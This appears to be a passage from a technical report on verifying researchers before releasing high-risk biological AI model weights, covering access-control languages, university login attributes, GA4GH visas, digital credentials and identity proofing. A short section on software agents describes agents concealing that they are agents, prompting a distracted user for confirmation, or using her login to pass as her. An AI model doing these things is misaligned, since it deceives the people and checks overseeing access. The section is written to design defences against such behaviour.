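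Crampton and Morisset try to guarantee this by tracking missing attributes. In their policy language, a condition can be matched, unmatched or impossible to evaluate because an attribute is missing. If it can't be evaluated, the system works out the decision both ways, as if the condition had matched and as if it had not, and keeps the set of possible results. It grants access only if permit is the only result in the set. They prove that if all the conditions are well behaved, removing information can only make this set larger. Hiding an attribute can therefore lead to a denial, but it can't get a requester access that would otherwise be refused.

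They then found, "somewhat unexpectedly", that even the simplest condition can go wrong, because a person can have several values for one attribute. If the worker hides her job at B but not her job at A, the system still has a value for her employer. That value is not B, so the system treats the condition as unmatched and never uses its method for handling missing attributes.

One remedy is to make sure that each source returns either all of a person's values for an attribute or none. Then a requester who hides one job must hide both, and the system can detect that the values are missing. Crampton and Morisset acknowledge that this may not hold where nobody has much control over the sources, as with 80 universities. For such cases they prove a weaker result, which is that if a policy avoids certain operators, including ordinary negation, and the system permits a partial request, it would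 also have permitted the full one.

The worked policy meets this standard because each condition on the requester requires a suitable record to exist, and the formula joins these conditions with "and" and "or", never "not". Removing records can make such a formula false but never true, so a requester can lose access by hiding records but cannot gain it.

Policy writers can often get the same result by turning a prohibition into a requirement. "Deny if suspended" becomes "permit only if the developer's record is clear", and "all university staff except administrators" becomes a list of the categories that qualify. OASIS gives a similar reason for naming categories. For example, a rule might let everyone in an engineering department except the secretaries change source code. If the department merges with another whose secretaries have the title "administrative assistant", those assistants gain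 access by accident. A new partner university with its own job titles could cause the same problem.

A prohibition can still be safe if the requester cannot influence the record and a missing record leads to denial. The ban on downloads during a leak investigation meets both conditions, because the developer holds the record and the nested algorithms block the download if there is an error.

A second job is harder to verify. To require that a researcher not work for company B, the developer needs someone who can vouch for all her employers, and her university usually knows only about its own contract with her. The developer can require her to sign a declaration that she has no conflicting job. This stops her from benefiting by staying silent, but a false declaration would still satisfy the policy. The declaration mainly gives the developer grounds to act if it later learns that she lied.

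Developers can test for attribute hiding automatically. Griesmayer and Morisset (2013), in *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, built a tool that searches first for a request in which hiding an attribute helps the requester, then for a proof that no such request exists. They demonstrated it on two simple policies. For a policy as small as the worked example, a script could also remove every combination of records from a test request and check that no denial turns into a permit, since six records have only 2⁶ = 64 subsets. Unlike a proof, this check covers only the requests tested.

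### Software agents acting for a researcher

An approved researcher might ask a software agent to download the model and set it up. If the agent logs in with her account, the decision point receives her project, affiliation and good standing, but nothing to show that the agent is making the request.

OASIS's draft lets a request separately describe who started it, any intermediary that passed it on, the code that generated it, the machine it came from and who will receive the result. A rule such as "deny if an intermediary is a software agent" would favor agents that do not declare themselves, because they would get the full access of the researcher they act for.

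The worked policy therefore requires positive evidence that the researcher took part. She must have confirmed the particular download within the previous ten minutes, for example by touching a hardware security key. An agent that passes as human still lacks this confirmation. However, an agent running on her computer could ask her to confirm when she is not paying attention, so the prompt should name the model and the destination of the files. If an agent may fetch the files after she confirms, the rule should also check the recipient, so that the weights go to her institution's machines rather than to wherever the agent runs.

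Requiring a person to confirm every action would defeat the purpose of an agent that sends thousands of queries to a hosted model. For hosted use, the developer can write a separate rule:

permit(agent, action) = permit(researcher, action) ∧ delegated(researcher, agent, action)

The researcher signs a record that names the agent, the model, the permitted actions and an end date. The agent can never do more than she can, and it loses access when she does, because the decision point rechecks her permission at each request. The record should also state whether the agent may pass its permission to other agents, and the system should refuse such transfers unless the record allows them.

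An agent might still use her login to access the hosted model as if it were her. Giving agents their own credentials removes the need for this but doesn't prevent it. As with other hosted use, the developer can tolerate more risk here than with a download.

### Choosing a rule language

Many organisations write access rules directly into the software that serves the files. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues argue in *Cedar* (2024) that such rules are hard to write correctly, to audit and to change. A programmer can easily drop a "not" or misplace a bracket, and an auditor has to read the program to find out who has access. A separate rule language keeps the policy in one place. According to Hu and colleagues, only that language and the available attributes limit the policies that ABAC can enforce.

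XACML, which OASIS maintains, is perhaps the best-known such language. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), a committee draft from February, makes XACML the XML form of the ACAL model described above. Writers can also express the same policies in JSON or YAML, which are lighter text formats. Version 3.0 remains the stable release. Developers may not want to depend on the draft yet, because a note in it says one section "needs a major rewrite", and the committee had three voting members according to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026).

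XACML can express the whole worked policy, including issuers, dates, sponsors and duties. A tool can check that a rule compares values of compatible types. But users may add their own functions and combining algorithms, so no general tool can analyse every policy completely. Crampton and Morisset argued in 2011 that XACML's meaning was poorly defined and counterintuitive. The new draft addresses part of this criticism with binding pseudocode for each combining algorithm.

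Cedar is an open-source language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products. Its designers left out some features to make policies easier to check. Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids access. Any applicable "forbid" overrides every "permit", the default is denial, and the policy writer cannot choose another combining algorithm. A policy also cannot impose duties, such as logging or second approval, because Cedar's grammar provides only for annotations, an effect, a scope and conditions. The developer's own software would have to handle those duties and supply each attribute's issuer and age as ordinary data for the rules to test.

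The policy language Cedar offers unusually strong checks. The developer describes its attributes in a schema, and a validator compares each policy with it. In an example from Cedar's documentation, the validator catches the misspelt attribute "numberOfLatpops". Another tool translates policies into logical formulas and determines whether two sets of policies permit exactly the same requests. If they do not, it produces a request on which they differ. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a to-do list application in which a seemingly harmless rewrite of a rule stopped interns from viewing their own lists, and the tool found the case. In their tests, translating and solving such a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

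For model weights, the most useful check is whether a new policy permits anything that the old one refused. The same method can check this, and a developer could require it before any change takes effect. The result is reliable for policies that pass validation, since Cutler and colleagues proved by hand that the translation neither misses real differences nor reports false ones. They also used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify properties such as default denial. Testing the working software against the verified model uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

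Cedar has one trap for policies about weights. If a policy causes an error, such as by reading an attribute that does not exist, the system ignores that policy, as both *How We Built Cedar* (2024) and the security guide for Cedar confirm. Ignoring a "permit" is harmless. Ignoring a "forbid" removes a ban. The validator requires writers to test that an optional attribute is present before they read it, which prevents the error but does not ensure the right outcome. "Forbid when a standing record exists and is suspended" passes validation, yet anyone without a record escapes the ban. The safe form reverses the test:

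```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"download", resource)
unless { principal has standing && principal.standing == "clear" };
```

This policy forbids every download unless a record exists and is clear. One Cloud Please, a blog on cloud computing, recommends the same pattern and adds that developers might override a permit decision whenever the response reports an error. For weights, that precaution is worth the occasional unnecessary refusal.

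NIST's Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) stores a policy as a graph instead of text. Users and files are assigned to attributes, and links between attributes specify the allowed operations. Software can trace the links back from a file to list everyone who can access it, which is difficult with written rules. But the list includes only people already in the graph, so the developer would have to add each outside researcher or import them automatically from the university's records. Limits such as "at most seven days old" are also awkward to express in a graph of memberships, and other software would have to remove expired links.

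| | XACML 4.0 draft | Cedar | NGAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | The writer chooses an algorithm | "Forbid" always wins | Prohibitions override permissions |
| Missing attribute | Empty value or Indeterminate, as the writer chooses | Error, and the system ignores the policy | No link, so no permission through it |
| Duties | Built in | Left to the developer's software | Events can trigger changes to the policy |
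| Main automatic check | Compatible types | Complete comparison of two policies | List of who can reach a file |

For the worked policy, Cedar seems the better choice if the developer can build the duties itself, because a mistaken change could release weights that nobody can get back. XACML makes more sense for an organisation that already uses it or whose rules depend heavily on duties. Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego, another popular rule language, in tests by Cutler and colleagues, but speed should not decide the choice because all three languages could easily handle a few downloads a day.

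### When a short list of names is better

Crampton and Morisset distinguish closed systems, in which every authorised user is known in advance, from open ones, in which some may not be. Attributes are most useful in open systems. A policy for downloading weights may look open but be mostly closed. In the worked policy, nobody can download the virus designer unless the access committee has named them on a project. The project record is therefore a list of known users, and the affiliation condition mainly excludes those who have since left their university.

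If the committee reviews every person anyway, the developer should ask what the other attributes add. With a dozen recipients at five universities, an employee can call each university once a month. This takes less work than agreeing on job categories with five institutions, connecting to their systems and testing the rules. With a list of approved people, an unlisted person also cannot gain access by hiding an attribute. The basic rule can be very short. In Cedar's policy guide, a rule letting one named user view one photograph takes only a few lines.

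A list works best for level 4 models, because each download requires a specific project and a human decision. Every entry still needs an end date. OASIS warns that naming individuals in rules does not scale well, and with 500 researchers the monthly telephone calls would become a full-time job. A developer with many recipients can combine the list with university status, as the worked policy does. For hosted use of a level 3 model, no committee needs to see each request, so the developer can rely on attributes alone.

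## How academic status and other attributes are recorded in credentials

The example policy in the previous section requires a university to report whether a requester is research staff, a doctoral student, a visiting scholar or an alumnus. Most university login systems cannot report this because they use a shorter list of standard categories. A developer that writes its rule before checking that list may require an attribute that nobody issues.

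The word "academic" can refer to a professor, a doctoral student, a visitor staying for one term, or someone who graduated ten years ago and still has a university email address. It can also refer to a scientist at a national laboratory that has no students. A university can discipline a professor but has almost no power over a graduate, so a developer that relies on the institution's supervision needs to know which kind of academic is requesting access.

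### What the eduPerson categories separate and what they merge

Universities commonly describe their members to outside services with a vocabulary called eduPerson. Internet2, a US consortium for research networks, created it, and REFEDS, an international group for research and education login networks, has managed it since 2018. REFEDS's *eduPerson* lists August 2022 as the date of the newest version. The affiliation attribute allows eight values: faculty, student, staff, employee, member, affiliate, alum and library-walk-in.

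| Person | Likely value | Who else may have the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Professor or postdoc | Faculty | Lecturers who do no research |
| Doctoral student | Student | First-year undergraduates |
| Visiting scholar | Member or affiliate | As member, everyone in good standing; as affiliate, parents of students and event volunteers |
| Administrator | Staff | Professors, in some countries |
| Graduate | Alum | Other graduates |

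The vocabulary therefore separates current members from graduates fairly well, but it has no value for "does research" or "doctoral student", so it merges the groups that are most important to distinguish under the worked policy.

A person can also have several affiliation values at once. The sample login message in Internet2's *eduPersonAffiliation* lists one person as member, faculty, employee and alum. A rule should therefore check for "faculty" and ignore "alum", because rejecting everyone with the value "alum" would shut out professors who work where they studied.

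The same affiliation value can mean different things at different universities. Internet2's *eduPerson object class specification* (2016) leaves the criteria to each institution and asks only that a reasonable person find them plausible. It calls "staff" and "employee" particularly unreliable across borders. AAF's *eduPersonAffiliation*, the Australian definition, uses "employee" for someone other than staff, such as a contractor, while Feide's *eduPersonAffiliation*, the Norwegian definition, includes both faculty and staff. A rule that admits employees would therefore accept a Norwegian professor and an Australian contractor but reject an Australian professor.

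"Faculty" is safer, but Feide, the Norwegian login network, also uses definitions that cover schools, so someone with that value may teach at a primary school. The developer therefore needs its own list of institutions whose "faculty" value it will accept. Research institutes and companies can also belong to login networks, and a list lets the developer include a national laboratory without admitting every organisation in the network.

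Over the years people have asked for more values, such as "contractor", and a REFEDS subcommittee is reviewing the list. A developer doesn't need to wait for that review, because eduPerson has a second attribute, the entitlement, which names a right to use a particular resource. The developer and the universities could agree in writing on who counts as a researcher eligible to request models, and each university would assign the entitlement to the people who qualify. Internet2 explains that the university then applies the criteria itself, and the recipient learns only that the person has the entitlement.

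A special attribute solves the problem of definition, but eighty universities would have to set it up and maintain it for one AI company. A definition shared by several developers would be more realistic. Without one, a developer can ask for "faculty" and have its own staff check whether the person does research.

### Who signs what in a university login

A university federation is a group of institutions and online services that accept each other's logins under common rules. Most are national, such as InCommon in the United States. Each federation publishes a register of its members and the public keys used to check their signatures.

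When the chemist from the earlier example logs in to the developer's site, the process has four steps:

1. She selects her university, and the developer's site sends her browser to the university's login server, called an *identity provider*.
2. She logs in there. The developer never sees her password.
3. The identity provider looks up her directory record and writes a short message, called an *assertion*, with an identifier and attributes such as "faculty@university-x". It signs the message with the university's private key.
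4. Her browser takes the message back to the developer's site, which checks the signature against the key in the federation's register. The site also checks that the message is recent and answers its own request.

The signature shows that University X's server issued the statement and that nobody changed it on the way. The server copies whatever the directory contains, so a valid signature doesn't mean that anyone in the personnel office checked her record that day. The developer should also check that the part after the @ sign matches the signer. For example, the developer should reject "faculty@university-y" if University X signed it, because University X can vouch only for its own staff.

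The developer's information about the chemist depends on what her university releases. REFEDS published three standard categories for releasing this information in 2023, and InCommon (2024) encourages its members to adopt them. *Anonymous access* gives the developer her affiliation and institution. *Pseudonymous access* adds a code that stays the same on each visit but differs from the codes other services receive. *Personalized access* adds her name and email address. Pseudonymous access may be enough for a hosted model at a low risk level, because the developer can count one user's queries and suspend the account. For a download, the developer needs personalized access, or it will not know whose copy to look for after a leak.

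The chemist also gives up some privacy to her university, because its login server handles each visit and can record that she went to an AI developer's site.

### The REFEDS Assurance Framework

The attribute "faculty@university-x" doesn't show how the university established the person's identity or how soon it would notice if she left. The REFEDS Assurance Framework 2.0 (2023) defines standard tags that a university can use to provide this information at each login. Each tag applies to one person, so a university can make stronger promises about its professors than about its visitors. Before using any tag, the university must meet baseline requirements, such as trusting the login system enough to use it for its own services.

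The first group of tags concerns **identifiers**. With the main tag, the university promises that an identifier belongs to a single person, that it can contact that person, and that it will never give the identifier to anyone else. The developer stores its approvals under the identifier, so if a university gave a departed virologist's identifier to a new student, the student would inherit the virologist's approval.

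Readable login names, which look like email addresses, carry more of this risk because eduPerson permits universities to reuse them. A university can promise never to reuse a name, or to wait at least a year before doing so. If it promises only to wait, REFEDS suggests that services close any account unused for a year.

The second group describes **identity assurance**, in three levels.

| Level | Evidence of identity | What the university checks |
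|---|---|---|
| Low | None; the person states who they are | That the person is human and controls the contact address they gave |
| Medium | A valid, nationally recognised document, or a statement from an authority the university accepts | Also that the evidence looks genuine and appears to belong to the person |
| High | As for medium | Also any security features, and a trusted source that confirms the identity exists |

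At the high level, if the university issues a means of logging in, such as a security key, it must deliver it into the person's own hands. If nobody supervises the check, as when someone uploads a passport photograph from home, both medium and high carry extra requirements. (The next section describes how such checks work.)

A separate tag, "local-enterprise", means that the university considers the person's account good enough for its own critical systems, such as those that manage spending or student records. A developer can infer from the tag that the university has accepted the same risk with its own money and data, although the tag does not specify a particular procedure.

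A developer that wants the "high" level should also require the tag for version 2 of the framework. Without that tag, "high" refers to version 1, which let universities choose among outside standards. A service could not tell which standard a university had used, and some of those standards lacked checks that version 2 requires, such as proof that a person controls a login device from another organisation.

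The third group concerns **freshness**. A university uses one tag to promise that its login server reflects changes in a person's affiliation within 31 calendar days, and the other to promise this within one working day. Both tags cover the values faculty, student, staff, employee and member, but not affiliate, so neither promise applies to a visiting scholar listed as "affiliate".

The promised period starts when the university updates its official record, which may be well after the person has left. Suppose a postdoc leaves on 30 June and the personnel office enters her departure on 20 July, back-dated to 30 June. A university with the 31-day tag may describe her as faculty until 20 August, 51 days after she left, without breaking its promise. Some universities also let people keep their status for a while, which does not affect the tag. REFEDS gives the example of students who remain students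 until the end of the semester after they graduate.

The tags also do not require the university to close a person's account when they leave or to tell the developer about the departure. They do not cover entitlements, departments or projects. If the developer stores the affiliation for up to seven days, as in the worked policy, those days must be added to the university's 31, for a total of up to 38.

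REFEDS bundles the tags into two profiles, Cappuccino and Espresso. Cappuccino is for low-risk research uses and requires a unique identifier, medium identity assurance and the 31-day freshness promise. Espresso differs only in requiring high identity assurance. A developer that wants the one-day promise must ask for it separately, even from universities that meet Espresso. If a university releases none of the covered affiliation values for a person, it can claim Espresso for that person without any freshness promise.

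Neither profile covers the strength of the login. GÉANT, the European research network organisation, recommends combining Espresso with multi-factor login, in which a password alone is not enough.

A developer could therefore require "faculty" from a listed university, the Espresso profile under version 2, the one-day tag and multi-factor login for a download of the virus designer. The developer would still have no independent check, since universities assert the tags about themselves. These requirements would also exclude researchers whose universities do not send the tags, even if those universities are careful.

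### A GA4GH visa, field by field

Genomic data repositories also have to assess researchers they do not know, often using statements from several organisations. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genomic data, designed the Passport format for this purpose. A passport is a bundle of signed statements called *visas*, which can come from different organisations. A decision point, which GA4GH calls a clearinghouse, reads the visas and applies its own policy.

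One type of visa records permission to use "a dataset or other object", so a developer could use it for model weights. Suppose the chemist's request to download the virus designer has gone to the developer's access committee and the committee has approved it. Her visa might look like this:

| Field | What it contains | In the chemist's visa |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The organisation that signs the visa | Developer's visa service |
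| Subject | The person's identifier in the issuer's system | researcher-4821 |
| Type | The kind of statement | ControlledAccessGrants |
| Value | The content of the statement | Virus designer, version 2.1 |
| Source | The organisation that made the statement | Developer's access committee |
| By | The authority of whoever made it | "dac", a data access committee |
| Asserted | When the source made the statement | 16 November 2026 |
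| Issued at | When the issuer created this visa | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | When the visa stops being valid | 8 December 2026 |
| Conditions | Other visas that must accompany it | Faculty at University X, as stated by the university's own information system |

A real visa gives the dates in seconds since 1970 and identifies the model and the source by web addresses. It does not contain the chemist's name, because GA4GH advises issuers to leave out personal details that are not needed for the decision.

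**Issuer and source** are often different. A university might state that someone is on its faculty, while a national computing centre signs the visa. The clearinghouse must then trust both, as well as the *broker*, the service that assembles the passport.

**Subject** identifies the chemist only within one issuer's system. Her university may identify her as "jc42" and the developer as "researcher-4821". To combine their visas, the clearinghouse also needs a LinkedIdentities visa, in which a trusted organisation states that both accounts belong to the same person. A mistaken link would let one researcher use another's approval.

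The **by** field has five possible values. "Self" means that the researcher made the statement about herself, which is enough for accepting terms of use but not for proving employment. "Peer" means that a person with the same status vouched for her. "System" refers to an organisation's database, "so" to a signing official who can bind the organisation, and "dac" to the committee responsible for the grant. If the field is missing, the clearinghouse must treat the authority as unknown and refuse the visa wherever its policy requires a particular value.

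**Asserted** is easy to overlook. In GA4GH's own example, a Stanford official states that someone is on the faculty, and the issuer creates the visa 351 days later with an expiry date two weeks ahead. The visa is new but the statement behind it is nearly a year old. A clearinghouse can guard against this by setting a maximum age for statements and allowing access only if

now + requested duration < min(expiry, asserted + maximum age)

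If affiliations could be at most seven days old, the Stanford visa would fail on the day it was created. The check depends on an accurate date, and GA4GH lets an issuer enter the current time if the source keeps its records up to date but does not store when it made each statement.

**Conditions** tie the committee's decision to the chemist's job. When University X stops issuing her a faculty visa and the last one expires, her grant stops working without any action by the committee. Conditions can join required visas with "and" or "or", but they cannot require that a visa be absent, so they meet the previous section's standard that withholding information must never increase access. They also cannot refer to dates, so the clearinghouse must apply its age limit to the affiliation visa separately. Software that cannot evaluate conditions must reject any visa that contains them.

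### Affiliation, researcher status and controlled access

Three types of visa are most relevant to model weights, and each supports a different claim about the requester.

An AffiliationAndRole visa states a person's role at an institution. The terms "faculty", "student" and "member" come from eduPerson and are ambiguous. GA4GH warns that "faculty", for example, can mean someone who does research, someone who teaches, or someone in education who works with students. Organisations may define more precise roles in coordination with GA4GH, which gives "researcher" at a medical school as an example. The format also covers people without an institution, such as citizen scientists.

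A ResearcherStatus visa records that someone has recognised the person as a researcher under a written standard. Its value is the address of a document describing that standard, so a developer can read what "researcher" means before relying on the visa. This makes the visa better evidence than "faculty" for a rule about research. GA4GH uses it for *registered access*, in which a person qualifies once for a whole class of data. Registered access also requires an AcceptedTermsAndPolicies visa showing that the person has agreed to the ethical conditions.

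A ControlledAccessGrants visa, like the chemist's, records a decision about one person and one asset. Of the three visa types, only this one can record the project approval that Carter and Butchello require for a level 4 download. The other two could support hosted access at level 3.

### Credentials that the researcher carries

In a university login, the identity provider writes a new statement for every visit. In the *verifiable credentials* model, for which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains a standard, the university signs a credential once. The researcher keeps it in a *wallet*, usually a phone app, and can show it to anyone she chooses. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID for Verifiable Credential Issuance* (2025) points out that the university need not take part when she shows it. The university therefore doesn't learn which sites she visits, and she can prove her status even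 when its server is down.

Such a credential may contain everything the university knows about her. Yasuda, in *Verifiable Credentials*, describes how the holder shows only the subset that a request needs, which is called selective disclosure. One common method works as follows:

1. The university lists the facts, such as her name, date of birth, department and affiliation.
2. It adds a different random string, called a *salt*, to each fact and computes a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work back to the original: hash = H(salt, name of the fact, value).
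3. It signs the list of hashes and gives her the signed list together with the facts and salts.
4. To prove her affiliation, she sends the signed list, the affiliation and its salt. The developer recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the list.

The developer now knows that the university vouched for her affiliation, and it can't learn anything useful from the other hashes. The salts are essential because eduPerson has only eight affiliation values, so without them anyone who received the list could hash all eight and see which one matched.

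The chemist could still give a copy of her credential to a friend. To prevent the friend from using it, the university can include a public key in the credential, and her wallet then proves at each use that it holds the matching private key. IETF's *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft specification from the body that sets internet standards, makes this check optional for the recipient, but a developer should require it for access to model weights.

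Unlike the login, a carried credential can be out of date, because the chemist may show it months after the university signs it. The developer therefore needs a short expiry date or a way to check whether it is still valid. The signed list is also identical each time she shows it, so two services that compare their records can tell that the same person visited both, even if neither knows her name. An issuer can protect her privacy by giving her a batch of single-use credentials.

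Selective disclosure also lets requesters routinely hide attributes, so the earlier advice to write requirements instead of prohibitions is even more important here.

### European wallets in late 2026

The European Union is attempting the largest rollout of such wallets. Under a regulation in force since May 2024, every member state must offer citizens, residents and businesses at least one wallet, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. Nearly all member states will miss the deadline of 24 December 2026.

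No EU digital identity wallet was in use or certified at the start of 2026, according to a document from the EU's cybersecurity agency quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. By mid-September, three of the 27 EU countries had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a vendor's tracker covering 37 jurisdictions, still listed three in production in late October, along with eight public pilots and 22 closed ones. Liang (2026) reports in *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* that Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January with around 40 partners. In early December, a Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said the European Commission was still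 working on certification requirements.

The Latvian wallet is to hold education records as well as identity cards and driving licences. The education records will be of limited help in verifying academic status, because a developer usually needs to know whether someone works at a university now, and a diploma only proves that they graduated.

A credential for current academic status is at an earlier stage. REFEDS set up a group to define one because the existing formats for educational credentials covered skills and short courses, and there was no agreed version of eduPerson. Slides from a June 2025 group meeting (REFEDS, 2025) describe a credential for "a basic academic identity" and report that the protocols for transferring credentials were too broad for different products to work together.

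Since then the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID4VC High Assurance Interoperability Profile* (2025) has narrowed the choice to two credential formats. REFEDS's *eduPersonCredential*, a set of draft definitions, covers one of these and a W3C format that the profile does not use. The draft allows only one affiliation value per credential, whereas eduPerson allows several, so a professor who is also a graduate would need two credentials or have to omit one affiliation.

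For now, a developer should base academic access on university logins and treat wallets as a second route. Requiring a wallet would exclude people. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, guidance from RIA, the responsible Estonian authority, confirms that wallet use is voluntary, and researchers outside Europe may not have one.

### NIST's work on attribute metadata

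Hu and colleagues proposed attaching a measure of confidence to each attribute. NIST later worked out what information such a measure would need, and its report *Attribute Metadata* (2018) proposes fields to accompany an attribute's value. Some describe provenance, including who created the value, who supplied it, and whether the supplier is the authoritative source or relied on the person's own statement. Others record who verified the value, how and when they did so, and when the value expires. There are also fields for security classification and for privacy, such as the uses to which the person has consented.

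The chemist's affiliation could then come with a note that the personnel office created it and that the university last checked it against her contract on 1 December. A GA4GH visa has fields for most of the provenance and the dates but no standard field for the method of verification. The value "system" in the visa means that a university database supplied her affiliation, but the database entry could come from a signed contract or from a web form that she filled in herself.

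A second NIST guide, *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (2019), covers attribute assurance, the grounds for relying on an attribute in an access decision. Assurance depends on whether the value is accurate, whether the system protects it in storage and transit, and whether it is available and up to date when the decision point needs it. Organisations can grade their attributes on these criteria.

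A single grade is convenient but can hide why an attribute is weak. An affiliation that was well verified two months ago might receive the same grade as one the researcher has just entered herself, though the first needs only an update and the second needs an independent source. Setting a minimum for each field is safer for weight downloads. Few developers can expect universities to send all this information, but they can still use the list as questions to ask a university before accepting its attributes.

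### The formats compared

| Format | What it proves | Whom the developer must trust | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| University login with eduPerson | The university's directory lists the account holder in a broad category | The university, and the federation that publishes its key | Affiliation, plus name and email address if the university releases them; the university can see the visit |
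| The same login with REFEDS tags | Also how the university says it checked the person's identity and how quickly it updates affiliations | The university's account of its own procedures | Also the level of each check |
| GA4GH visa | A particular organisation made a particular statement about an account on a stated date | The source, the issuer and the broker | The statement, usually without a name; a full passport also shows grants for unrelated projects |
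| Verifiable credential with selective disclosure | The issuer signed the facts shown and, if the developer checks the key, the requester's wallet holds the credential | The issuer, and the wallet that protects the key | Only the facts shown, though repeated use can link visits; the issuer need not learn of them |
| Diploma in a wallet | The person completed a degree | The university that awarded it, and the wallet | The degree, but nothing about present employment |
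| Attribute with NIST metadata | Nothing further by itself; it describes where the value came from and how someone verified it | Whoever wrote the metadata | Details of the checks and of the person's consent |

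## Checking that a requester's attributes are true

Even a correctly signed credential may be out of date, and many requesters have no usable credential, so the developer often needs other evidence. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, which stop automated and careless applications before anyone spends time on them.

### Eight checks, from cheapest to most expensive

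The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open | Cost to the requester | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent to an institutional mailbox | The requester can read mail at that address today | Whether the address belongs to staff, a graduate or an intruder | A minute | Almost nothing once automated |
| Login through the university | The requester controls an account that the university lists in some category | How current the listing is, and whether the person does research | A minute, if the university takes part | Joining a login network and maintaining the software |
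| Staff pages and publications | Someone of this name works, or worked, in the field | Whether the requester is that person and still has the post | Sending a few links | About ten minutes of staff time |
| ORCID record | The requester controls a particular research profile | Anything in the profile that she typed herself | A minute, or an hour to fill in a new profile | A few minutes of staff time |
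| Identity document with a live check | The requester is the person named in a document that appears genuine | Where she works and why she wants the model | Ten minutes, and handing over passport data and a picture of her face | A fee for each check, and a duty to protect the data |
| Call to a contact found independently | Someone reachable through the institution confirms the facts | Whether that person knows the facts or is doing a friend a favour | A few days' wait | Half an hour or more, across time zones and languages |
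| Written confirmation by the institution | An official stands behind stated facts on a given date | Whether the official checked, and what changes later | Days or weeks of waiting | Finding out who may sign, and sending reminders |
| Project or funding records | A project with this aim exists and someone agreed to support it | Whether it needs this model, and what else she might do with it | Revealing unpublished plans | Time from someone who understands the science |

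The last three checks also take up the time of people at the institution or the funder, who usually gain nothing from helping.

Small changes in procedure can make a simple check much stronger. NIST requires an emailed code to have at least six random digits, expire within 24 hours and work only once. The developer learns more if it sends the code to the address on the university's staff page instead of the one in the application. A correct reply then connects the requester with the person on the page, which neither emailing a code nor looking up the page does alone.

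ORCID is a free register that gives each researcher a permanent number. The numbers are public, so typing one into a form doesn't prove that it belongs to the requester, and the developer should ask her to log in to her ORCID account. Each entry in a profile shows who added it. If her university added her current post, the entry is about as reliable as the university's own records. If she added it herself, it is no better evidence than her telling the developer directly.

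When calling to verify a requester, the developer should look up the phone number independently, for example on the institution's main website, and ask open questions. "What does she work on?" is harder to answer falsely than "Does she work on gene therapy?" A written confirmation should also state particular facts, such as her role, its end date and her supervisor, because a letter that only calls her a valued colleague contains no facts that the decision point can test.

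Several checks are worth more than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose that one applicant in 100 is an impostor, and that a check passes every genuine applicant and one impostor in ten. About one in 1,000 of those who pass is then an impostor. A second, independent check that is equally good reduces this to about one in 10,000. But if the first check is an emailed code, and anyone who controls the mailbox can also pass the second check, the figure stays at about one in 1,000. A developer that has already emailed a code should therefore choose a telephone call over another email.

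A real scientist who plans to misuse the model can pass all eight checks without lying about anything except her plans.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's list

Carter and Butchello sort most of these checks by the model's risk level. Level 1 requires no checks, and each higher level adds checks to those required at the levels below it.

| Risk level | What the developer checks | Suggested evidence |
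|---|---|---|
| 2 | Working contact details | Automated check of an email address or telephone number |
| 2 | Affiliation with an institution or group that has a legitimate interest in biological AI tools | Institutional email address; membership of a relevant group; reasonable explanation of the affiliation; a website or other public source if the institution is unfamiliar |
| 3 | Identity, with more certainty | Telephone or video call, or government-issued identification |
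| 3 | Membership of the scientific community | Publications, ORCID or conferences; public information that the employer's mission is relevant; a reasonable explanation if the rest is not enough |
| 3 | Training | A module on preventing misuse, if one is available |
| 4 | A specific project that needs the tool | Grant or other funding documents; institutional support or oversight; another person at the institution who knows the plans |

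The levels in the table apply to downloads. For hosted access, as explained earlier, the developer uses the checks for one level lower.

Carter and Butchello adapted the list from the practices of companies that make DNA to order, which check customers more closely when a sequence resembles one from a pathogen or toxin. For these orders, the companies often ask for documents proving that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer. The list requires less than this, even at level 4. The difference may be justified because a model supplies no physical material. But a developer cannot take back a downloaded model, whereas a DNA company can refuse a customer's next order.

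The list leaves a lot to judgement. At level 3, a telephone call can replace a passport, although a call from a stranger is weak evidence of who she is. For a download, a developer would do better to require the passport and use the call to confirm her job. The list also includes no check on whether the requester can keep the files safe, so a careful virologist with a badly secured server could pass at level 4.

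Many of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that level 2 checks could reduce risk without burdening users much. But developers with few resources or high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration process for years. Levels 3 and 4 need continuing support, and Carter and Butchello favour shared platforms that would check requesters for many developers.

### Identity proofing under NIST's guidelines

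"Check government-issued identification" can mean anything from glancing at an emailed scan to arranging an appointment with a trained official. NIST's July 2025 guidelines are much more precise. They divide identity proofing into three steps. *Resolution* collects enough information to single out one person, *validation* confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and *verification* confirms that the applicant is the person the issuer gave it to. The guidelines also define three identity assurance levels (IALs).

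| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Remote or on site, with or without staff | Same as IAL1 | On site with a trained agent, who may appear by video at a controlled kiosk |
| Evidence | One "fair" document or better | One "fair" and one "strong", two "strong", or one "superior" | Same as IAL2 |
| Linking the person to the evidence | For example, a code sent to a confirmed address | A face comparison, a code posted to a confirmed address, or a login to a related account | A comparison with the portrait or other biometric data; the provider also keeps a biometric sample |
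| Main threats | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities | Also basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception | Also advanced forgery and deception |

An employee card can count as fair evidence. Strong evidence must include a picture of the holder or other biometric data, and its issuer must be under regular public oversight. Superior evidence must also include data that the issuer has digitally signed, as a passport with a chip does.

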